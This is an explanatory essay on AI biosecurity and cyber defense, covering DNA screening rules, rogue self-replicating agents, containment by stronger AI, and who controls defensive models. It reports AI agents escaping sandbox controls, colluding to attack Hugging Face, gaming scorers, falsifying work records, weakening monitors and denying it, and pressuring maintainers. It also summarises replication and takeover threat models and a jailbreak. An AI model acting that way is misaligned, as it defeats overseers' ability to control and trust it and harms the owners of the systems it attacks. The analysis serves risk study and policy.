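Until late 2026, American sellers decided for themselves whether to screen orders. Sellers who skipped screening saved money and could win orders that careful competitors had turned down. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing a sequence from the 1918 pandemic flu. This suggests that better screening software would have solved only part of the problem.

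The US government had tried to create an incentive by making federal funding for the life sciences conditional on buying from suppliers that followed its 2024 framework, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. It was still due to become stricter on October 13, 2026, when suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they didn't resemble a listed one. Less than two weeks before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

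The replacement came on November 5. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
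- Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software itself, where the government previously relied on suppliers' own assurances.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use.

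The software will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports three experts' comments to the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt welcomed the policy but criticized the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that the policy merely encourages manufacturers to take back the many already in use. She added that synthesis isn't the only way to alter DNA.

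The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover people who take no federal money. NTI thinks that suppliers with both kinds of customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the screening requirement. In June, Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The DNA sellers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Responsible sellers already pay for screening, so they gain when a law makes their competitors pay too.

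The European Commission has also included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand as well, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States. For that to happen, the rules would have to cover most of the American market, which the November policy doesn't do.

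### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attack gets past every check, the next chance to limit it is to detect the infection. Infected people often shed traces of a virus, so a laboratory can find it in a city's sewage before many patients reach a hospital. Sequencing, which reads the genetic code in a sample, can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for.

If infections double weekly, a system that detects an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gives defenders an extra 6.6 weeks, nearly half of the 100-day target for developing a vaccine.

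A sewage sample contains genetic material from a huge number of harmless organisms, so a stronger AI system should help pick out an unfamiliar threat. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If that works, a clinic far from a large laboratory could use it, but the company's own description isn't independent evidence that it does.

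People still have to collect the samples, run the sequencing machines and pay for both when there is no outbreak, and someone has to act on the results. Gharbia, Sundaram and James argue in *Seeing the Signal Before the Storm* that preventing catastrophic harm depends partly on reading early signals scattered across separate systems. For example, a hospital may see three unusual cases of pneumonia while a city laboratory finds an unfamiliar sequence, and neither knows about the other. AI could connect the two records if both organizations agreed to share them, but sharing them raises the same privacy and permission questions as sharing computer logs.

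AI may also help investigators identify who caused an outbreak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert panel, warns that AI could help design agents that existing methods can't trace, but says AI can also help those methods keep up. The ability to trace attacks might deter a government that fears retaliation. It would do little against someone who doesn't care about getting caught, and it doesn't slow an outbreak that has already begun.

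### Drugs and vaccines

A frontier system's most obvious advantage is in designing a countermeasure, but design is only part of the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a vaccine takes 100 days, with ten for design and 90 for testing, approval and manufacturing. If infections double every week, they would grow about 20,000-fold before the vaccine was ready. An AI that cut design to one day would reduce that growth to about 8,200-fold. Halving the other 90 days instead would reduce it to about 230-fold.

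Even a perfect vaccine designer would therefore leave most of the delay in place. People have to take the vaccine in a trial, and their bodies need time to respond. A factory has to make the doses, and nurses have to give them. AI can help with some of this. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, Hindustan Times reports. The cost of the ingredients fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

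Approval may be easier to speed up than manufacturing, because it depends partly on rules. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators. He recommends that regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, and says reform might help with biodefense. Emergency procedures are already much faster, and the first Covid vaccines took less than a year. A regulator that relaxed its standards too far could approve a vaccine that harmed people or didn't work, and fewer people might then accept the next one.

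Defenders can avoid much of the delay by starting before an outbreak. Messenger RNA vaccines carry instructions for the body to make a harmless piece of a virus, so developers can target a different virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the product the same. Governments could also stockpile treatments for the most likely threats, or pay for a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, like the universal flu vaccine that Toner suggested. Preparing this way is a good use of an adaptation buffer, because the trials can run at normal speed while nobody is sick. But an attacker who knew what was in the stockpile could choose a threat it doesn't cover.

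### Cleaner air and protective equipment

Some defenses work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is, so they also guard against attacks that nobody has thought of. Filters and ventilation remove particles from the air whether they carry measles or something new. *Far-UVC* lamps give off a kind of ultraviolet light that researchers hope can disinfect the air while people are in the room. Good masks protect nurses, power-station workers and others who can't stay at home.

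Cleaner air and masks also slow an outbreak while people wait for a vaccine. Suppose each infected person infects R others about five days after catching the disease. Infections then double weekly when R is about 1.64. If these measures prevented 40% of those infections, R would fall to 0.98, just low enough for the outbreak to shrink. If infections instead doubled every three and a half days, R would be about 2.7, and the same measures would only slow the doubling to about once a week. Stopping that outbreak would mean preventing at least 63% of infections.

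AI has the smallest role in cleaning indoor air. It might help researchers design better filters or test whether germicidal lamps are safe, but people have to buy, install and maintain the equipment in places like schools and buses. Building owners may see little reason to pay, since much of the benefit goes to people their visitors would otherwise infect elsewhere. Governments could start now, because this work doesn't require having stronger AI than anyone else.

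### Who expects defense to win?

Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because a biological agent spreads by itself while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people very quickly. He thinks monitoring, air purification, protective equipment and fast vaccines are worth developing, and that AI should help improve them. But he has limited expectations for them, and says safeguards that prevent an attack will be the main line of defense until technology changes the balance. He is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where he sees at least some chance that defense could keep up with AI attacks.

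Amodei's other reason is that an AI tutor could give people who want to attack the ability to do so. In the past, someone who could make a dangerous pathogen had usually spent years in training and had a career to lose, so people with the ability seldom had the motive. He thinks the best objection is that people with the motive may not use the ability, since many violent people are impulsive, and the work would take months and could infect them. He would bet against an immediate attack once one became possible, but he worries about the risk accumulating. For example, a 2% chance of a major attack each year would amount to an 18% chance over ten years.

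Esvelt is at least as worried about attackers, but is more confident in defense. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have the information to cause a pandemic on their own. The 2025 trial studied novices, so it doesn't test this prediction. In an interview for Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he said that nobody then knew of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released. If scientists learned how to build one, he said, many people could cause a pandemic and everyone else could do little about it.

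He thinks defense is still possible. His plan is to delay misuse, build systems that reliably detect new threats, and prevent nearly all infections, but it depends on preparation that most countries haven't made. An AI system that was better at designing vaccines would help less than protective equipment that essential workers already had when the outbreak began.

Gronvall's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should focus at least as much on how AI can expand the solutions as on how it threatens biosecurity. She would put more resources into vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Her argument doesn't depend on how much AI helps attackers, because natural outbreaks will keep happening.

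The spread of capable models weakens Amodei's main defense more than Esvelt's. Anthropic runs a separate filter that blocks answers related to biological weapons, and the filter accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. Users of an equally capable open-weight model could avoid such a filter, so protection would then depend on DNA suppliers, early detection and any vaccines and equipment prepared in advance.

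## Could stronger AI contain weaker AI that acts on its own?

A DNA supplier can ask a customer what an order is for, and the police can arrest someone who plans an attack. These steps work less well if the attacker is a weaker AI system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Such a system might also copy itself, so closing one account or seizing one computer would leave the other copies running.

### Copies that pay their own way

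In 2023, METR introduced the term *autonomous replication and adaptation* for the abilities an AI agent would need to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and cope with unfamiliar problems. A year later, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, it examined agents that no person or organization controls. In this scenario, an agent would earn money, spend it on chips, start more copies of itself on them and repeat the process.

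According to Longterm Wiki, METR's researchers concluded that even fairly weak agents could make a lot of money from crime, though they had earlier thought such agents might struggle to earn enough. For example, agents could pose as a boss or supplier in an email and ask for a payment. Agents that captured 5% of the market for such scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy chips from ordinary retailers or rent them through shell companies. METR saw no decisive barrier to their reaching thousands or millions of "human-equivalents", meaning enough copies to do the work of that many people. If the agents had expert security skills, they could spread the copies over hidden groups of computers, and authorities would probably find it impractical to shut them all down.

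METR's staff disagreed about how likely this was. Some doubted that barely capable agents would ever control more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At an illustrative $30,000 each, those chips would cost $300 million, which might be a year's income from the scams. But the agents would have to take that income from experienced criminals while banks and police tried to stop them. METR gave a specific test for this threat a lower priority and concentrated on broader abilities such as adaptation, according to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

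AISI tests the abilities separately in RepliBench, a set of long tasks. An agent has to obtain its own parameters, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access while evading human control. Developers guard the parameters of hosted models to make the first step hard. An open-weight model's parameters are already public, so a lagging system could skip the step that might stop a frontier system.

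The second step has become much easier. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, asked models to break into a remote computer, install a working AI model there and hand the task to the new copy. Live in the Future reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from about 6% for Anthropic's flagship model a year earlier. In one run, a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6, moved through virtual machines in four countries and left a working copy in each.

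Those models were following instructions. O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Futurism, said that malicious software had been copying itself for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had yet done this in the wild with local language models. The test also did not establish whether a copy could cover its own costs or survive a determined search. In a 2026 study quoted by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR said it expected the robustness of rogue deployments, in which AI runs outside its developer's control, "to increase substantially in the coming months".

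### What people have found in the wild

In October 2026, a group of researchers called Swarmchasers reported a "fleet" of AI agents on servers belonging to the Chinese company Tencent. The agents were trying to answer questions such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The answer was on Amap, Alibaba's map service, which blocks automated visitors. The researchers counted more than 2,600 attempts to get the data over 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*. Most failed, but the agents did get real data with a security key that another company had exposed in its public code.

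The researchers noticed that the agents had started using the word "fleet", which came from the researchers' own preliminary report. They added hidden text to the report inviting the agents to write to an inbox, and about ten messages arrived by the next day. According to Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), when a New York Times reporter sent questions, one agent replied that it was a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude, answering a factual question for a user, and that it wasn't coordinating with anyone.

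A model's description of itself is unreliable, but Tencent confirmed that the agents came from its tests of other companies' models. The researchers found no sign that the agents had coordinated in real time or entered private systems, and nothing suggests that they copied themselves or paid for their own computers. Tencent could stop the agents because it ran them, and it said it was tightening its network controls.

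The case is therefore much milder than METR's scenario, but it shows how an operator can lose track of agents with a harmless task. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, said in Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* that an agent asked to check her bank balance without her login details shouldn't respond by hacking the bank. The group thinks there are probably more fleets that haven't been discovered.

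In an earlier case, according to China's Ministry of State Security, a group of OpenAI agents posted more than 10,000 messages on a German programmers' wiki in May and June, and made backup pages when administrators deleted their posts (Global Times, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*). The ministry has an interest in publicizing American failures, but OpenAI has itself said that its agents used unauthorized message boards during training starting in May, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

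The closest match to METR's scenario may be the agents running on ARTEX that stole API keys and used them to pay for more theft. They financed part of their own work, but ARTEX is a tool that people launch. Nobody has publicly documented a self-supporting AI population without an owner. This is only modestly reassuring, because a well-hidden population would not have been documented.

### What the containing side has

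Every copy of a rogue system needs a computer, and nearly every computer has an owner who would want to regain control of it. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, list other advantages a defender may have: lawful access to money and staff, public credibility, and cooperation from the authorities. A rogue system can steal money and deceive people, but it can't go to court when a bank freezes its account. A leading developer can also run many copies of a stronger model to look for unusual traffic or unexplained chip purchases.

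How much these advantages matter depends on the speed of copying. Suppose the number of copies would double every week, but defenders find and shut down a fixed share each week. If they shut down 40%, 1,000 copies become about 6,200 after ten weeks. If they shut down 60%, only about 107 remain. Shutting down half would keep the number steady, so a somewhat better detector can turn growth into decline.

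This assumes that defenders can eventually find every copy. If 100 copies run on hidden machines and double every week, there will be about 100,000 after ten weeks, however well the defenders do elsewhere. Buying chips or moving stolen money would leave records, so the best chance of containment may come early, while the copies still have to deal with banks, shops and cloud companies.

### Does a defender need every dangerous skill?

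The LessWrong post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that an AI that can contain dangerous AI must be dangerous itself. The argument concerns existential threats, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. An aligned AI would need broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI to defend against such threats indefinitely without itself harming humanity's potential, though it might need more of some skills and less of others.

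The author gives human examples. Terrorists and the officers who stop them both need to know how to use guns, and both look for weak points in a target. Hackers and security professionals need much the same understanding of computers, and some people move from one job to the other. Two sides with different aims may still have to win the same smaller contests to achieve them.

The author also offers a reason to doubt the thesis. Defenders can sometimes block a whole category of attacks with a general countermeasure, without finding each one. Formally verifying an operating system, for example, takes very different skills from breaking into it. When a reader in the comments compared the thesis with the strategy-stealing assumption, the author answered that the thesis sets a lower limit on how capable defensive AI must be, that strategy-stealing sets an upper one, and that probably neither was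 entirely right.

Several defenses support the author's doubt. A shop can take its refrigerators off the internet without knowing how to hack them, and a DNA company can refuse an order without being able to make a virus. The thesis is more convincing when defenders are in a fast contest with an opponent that changes its methods, and have to anticipate its next move.

A leading developer could probably meet the thesis's requirement against a lagging system, since its model should have most of the weaker model's skills. The exceptions would be narrow, such as finding software flaws, where Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5. But meeting the requirement means building and running an AI that could itself do the damage, so the plan is safe only if the developer can control that AI.

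### Lawful defenders and lawless attackers

Barten and Martin ask whether defenders who have solved this problem could still lose. In their scenario, both sides have AI capable of taking over the world. The defensive AI does what its owners intend, and its owners have to obey the law. The attacking AI can break into servers, bribe people with stolen money and ignore borders.

They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take, each with different limits:

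| Legal form | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Few legal options outside them |
| Police | Act against lawbreaking AI in its own territory | Has to wait for a crime |
| Army | Act against foreign adversaries under the law of war | May escalate a conflict, and normally can't target its own citizens |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery may escalate a conflict |
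| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allows | Might need its own democratic mandate |

These limits could matter in a case like Tencent's, where the agents' traffic came from servers in Hong Kong and an American police AI would have had no authority. The easier route there was for the operator to act. Barten and Martin distinguish containment with the AI owner's approval from containment without it, and point out that some owners might want their AI to take over, perhaps because they believe it would run the world better.

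Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could threaten people or make their lives worse. The law also helps defenders, because a court order can make a cloud company shut down thousands of servers, which may be faster than breaking into each one. Defenders have the most difficulty when the servers are in a country that won't cooperate.

Their other main argument is the *single domain theorem*. Overlapping defenses can make up for each other's gaps, but if an attacker can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover, defenses in other domains don't help. This is true almost by definition. Suppose there are five routes to a catastrophe. If defenders reduce the risk on four to 1% but leave the fifth at 50%, the overall risk is 52%. Better cybersecurity would barely lower that risk if the fifth route were biological.

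In practice, the risk depends on whether such a route exists and whether a lagging system could use it. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring attackers and cybersecurity as moderately favoring them, though they call these ratings speculative. Some current agents can't find the busiest entrance to a zoo, so they don't seem close to a takeover, but lagging systems a few years from now could be far more capable.

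The paper also describes an invented case in which containment succeeds. A logistics AI passes its safety tests and then quietly spreads copies of itself through its partners' networks. Other systems detect the traffic and the unexplained computing, and people isolate its servers before it can do more. Success depends on known companies owning those servers and agreeing to act quickly.

One reader of the post, Seth Herd, thought that defenses like these could work against AI of roughly human ability, but not against a superhuman strategist. He saw them as a stopgap that might add months or years of safety. He also considered existing nuclear weapons the biggest danger, so they may be the one domain that defenders must not lose. Barten replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might threaten humanity, so planners should allow for either side winning. Another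 reader, Ben Pace, objected that much of the post seemed machine-written. Barten said that about half of it was written without AI help and that the authors stood by the rest.

### When the danger came from the frontier

In July 2026, a leading developer's own AI got out of control. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. The main model involved was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

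OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents took part even though they recognized in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

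The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They mostly tried to fool an automated scorer. However, a company that used such a model to protect its network would probably also score its work automatically, and an agent that optimized only for the score might hide alarms as readily as investigate them.

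Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. To understand it, staff gave the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents. The safeguards on hosted frontier models blocked this work, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the route the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

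The stronger AI was therefore the threat, and a weaker one, GLM-5.2, helped with the defense. This is one counterexample to the idea that weak AI can't defend against strong AI, but GLM-5.2 only helped people understand the break-in after it had happened, and the agents were working on a test rather than trying to survive. Hugging Face couldn't switch the agents off because they ran on OpenAI's computers. Three days after the period that METR studied, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it.

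People drew different lessons about open-weight models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that an American ban on Chinese models would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI called that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that the test couldn't be completed. The lack of refusals helped Hugging Face, but it would also help an attacker.

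### What would make a stronger defender trustworthy?

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A defensive model would presumably run with those safeguards on, but Greenblatt says their effectiveness was outside the investigation, so outsiders haven't confirmed OpenAI's claim. The Center for AI Safety reports that, in separate internal tasks, two OpenAI agents weakened a system meant to detect misbehavior, and one denied doing so. Anthropic and AISI have also analyzed an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to upload malicious code to a real software repository and pressured its maintainers to accept it.

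Running many copies of one model doesn't solve the problem, because the copies can share a flaw. If 100 separate defensive systems each have an independent 10% chance of turning against their owner, the chance that most of them do is practically zero. But if all 100 are copies of one model with a 10% chance of a shared hidden flaw, there is a 10% chance that all of them fail together. At least one of the July agents declined to join the attack after judging it malicious, but several hundred did join, so a developer can't count each copy as a separate safeguard. Karnofsky's hope that safe systems will outnumber dangerous ones therefore depends on the safe ones differing from each other, or being reliable for some reason other than their number.

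METR wants independent researchers to find the root causes of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training rewarded the bad behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Answering them fully could take weeks or months. The July investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. METR said this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The investigators also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as plane crash investigators, by law if necessary.

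Outsiders can also work inside a company before anything goes wrong. By late October, Anthropic had taken on six METR employees to monitor its safety practices, with access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI planned to tighten limits on what its research agents can reach, monitor their reasoning more closely, and change its training. These steps could reveal more problems, but nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model has none.

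For now, how much people need to trust a defending AI depends on its job. If it suggests a software repair or writes a proof, people or a separate checker can test the result before anyone relies on it. If it may enter networks and shut down servers within seconds, a mistake or betrayal does damage before anyone can check. Containing rogue AI seems to require such fast action more often than repairing software does, especially if the rogue copies spread quickly. Network owners could limit the danger by letting the defender isolate machines only in their own networks, keeping its activity records where it can't change them, and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible. Each limit would also slow the defender.

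### If stronger systems are harder to align

A developer's lead helps with containment only if the developer can trust the model that provides it. Suppose attackers' best model is five months behind the frontier, and a developer needs eight months after building a model to trust it with wide powers. The newest defender the developer can trust is then three months behind the attackers' best model. If stronger models take longer to check, the usable lead shrinks as AI improves, and it can become negative even if the measured lead stays the same.

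AI could help with the checking and shorten the eight months, but the developer would then need to trust that AI. Using an older, better-understood model to watch a newer one avoids some of that problem. OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards is a reason for hope, but agents have also weakened the system monitoring them.

If alignment does get harder with capability, using the strongest available system against a weaker rogue one could create a larger danger than the one it removes. Developers would do better to use defenders they understand, even if these are weaker, and to rely more on isolated networks, checked repairs and cooperation between computer owners. They would also have a reason to slow down, since today's strongest systems will later be the weaker ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the July attack a major warning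 shot that "might be the last one we get".

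## Who gets the protection, and who gains power from providing it?

Even a defensive AI that its developer can trust protects only the people who can use it or whose software it has helped repair. The developer normally decides who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI made that decision differently in 2026, and in June the US government overruled Anthropic.

### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic picked organizations as its Glasswing partners, and the first 50 or so included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as the big software companies, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). The 150 that joined in June came from industries such as power, water, health care and communications, and many of them maintain software that other organizations rely on. Anthropic looked for code whose failure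 would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This rule lets a scarce resource protect many people. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a dentist gets the repair without applying to anyone. But the dentist's booking system may come from a small local company that isn't a partner, and no partner will notice if the practice has left an old server open to the internet.

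In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program people can apply to join. It automatically verifies their identity so that the models refuse less of their security work. In April OpenAI added more tiers and gave customers in the highest ones access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says the company wanted objective criteria that would let legitimate defenders of all sizes qualify. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Members still may not steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

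Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's more restrictive one. The two differed less at the highest tier, because OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed a general version of these schemes, called *differential access*, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Developers would promote access to low-risk cyber capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Defenders would have priority at every level, even the most restrictive, so that they could prepare before attackers got something similar. Mythos Preview roughly fits the deny-by-default category, and OpenAI's program the managed one. Giving defenders priority over attackers doesn't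 settle which defenders should get access first.

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most 0.1% of that. Adding partners makes a leak more likely, as with PHP's advance notices to distributors. According to Risky Bulletin, a group of AI hobbyists gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, by using a contractor's leaked credentials and guessing where the model was running. Anthropic said they seemed only to have played around with it.

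A developer can shut off access through a stolen password, but it can't shut off a stolen copy of the model. Even so, giving many people access is safe only if the safeguards also hold against those users. Anthropic said on June 2 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities.

### The June directive

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It promised a broader trusted-access program soon.

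On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, whether inside or outside the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

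The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon had told senior White House officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could do it. If so, the order withdrew a model over something people could already do with weaker ones. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

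Officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. That day, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners in the United States and abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials early access to important new models and to its reports on misuse.

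Anthropic says a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The government's side also has some merit, since an official who waits for proof that a jailbreak is serious may not get it until after an attack. A rule written in advance could have set how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how hard it is to discover.

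### Who misses out

The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14, all friendly to the United States. They are India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and nine countries in Europe or North America. The list may be incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America. When CyberCartel targeted Latin American banks later that year, the banks could benefit from repairs to the products they had bought, but they probably had no model like Mythos for checking their own systems.

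Even a country on the list can lose access, as the June order applied to allies as well as rivals. The Stimson Center warns that governments may now avoid depending on American AI and turn to Chinese models. American developers could then have less influence over how other countries use AI, and those countries could end up using models with weaker safeguards.

Volunteer maintainers are short of time as well as access. The PHP Foundation called its slow repair of the flaw a structural failure and blamed it partly on a lack of resources, according to The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026). Calif's audit came through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that pairs researchers with open-source projects. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for its models, but sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. A project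 that has never had anyone to do that work would find it hard to qualify.

Small companies can do well if they are chosen for early access to advanced models. DT Next counts Calif, a small firm, among the select group that gets these models before their release. A competing startup outside the group can't offer customers the same tests. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* extends the concern to independent researchers, arguing that stricter release rules and the habit of passing security questions to weaker models make it harder for them to invent things that help defenders.

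Hospitals and water companies were among the partners that joined in June. In September, Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman would announce wider access for critical infrastructure and the public sector, after a wave of seemingly AI-assisted attacks on American water systems. But a rural hospital with one computer technician may never apply, and if it did, the technician would have a long list of flaws and no time to fix them. A service that finds and fixes the flaws would be more useful to such places than an account.

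### How protection becomes power

A company that does the work for thousands of hospitals, banks and power stations gains power over them, for four reasons.

The first is access, because a defender that stops attacks within seconds needs permission to read the network's traffic, change settings and switch machines off. Whoever controls it could use the same permissions to spy on the hospital or shut it down. Even a model with no such permissions gives its developer information. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this harmed its relations with customers.

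The company providing the protection also learns about security flaws before they are fixed. Anthropic was holding thousands of reports of unrepaired open-source flaws in November, and OpenAI's project on the Linux kernel produced hundreds of working exploits. This information is collected to help fix the flaws, but it would be just as useful to a thief or to an intelligence agency, which might pressure the company for a copy.

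The model can be used for attacks. Calif used early access to build a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself, for the Chinese messaging service WeChat. DT Next reports that a malicious hacker could have used the worm to compromise accounts rapidly. Calif does this work to warn defenders, and its customers depend on that remaining its aim.

Finally, the defender becomes hard to replace. After some years, its models have learned which alarms at a power station are false and which old machine the staff avoid restarting. A new company would need months to learn this, and the station would be less safe in the meantime. The station's operator therefore gains little leverage by threatening to leave, even if the defender raises its price or changes its terms.

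These sources of power reinforce one another. A company with only a secret list of its discoveries can harm people once, after which they'll probably replace the company. If it also runs their defenses, it can decide which of those discoveries they hear about.

Governments could gain the same power if, as Brockman suggested, they had to repair other people's servers. In a modest precedent from 2021, a court let the FBI delete files from hundreds of American email servers without first telling the owners. Hackers had left the files there as hidden access points. The FBI deleted them but left the underlying flaws for the owners to repair.

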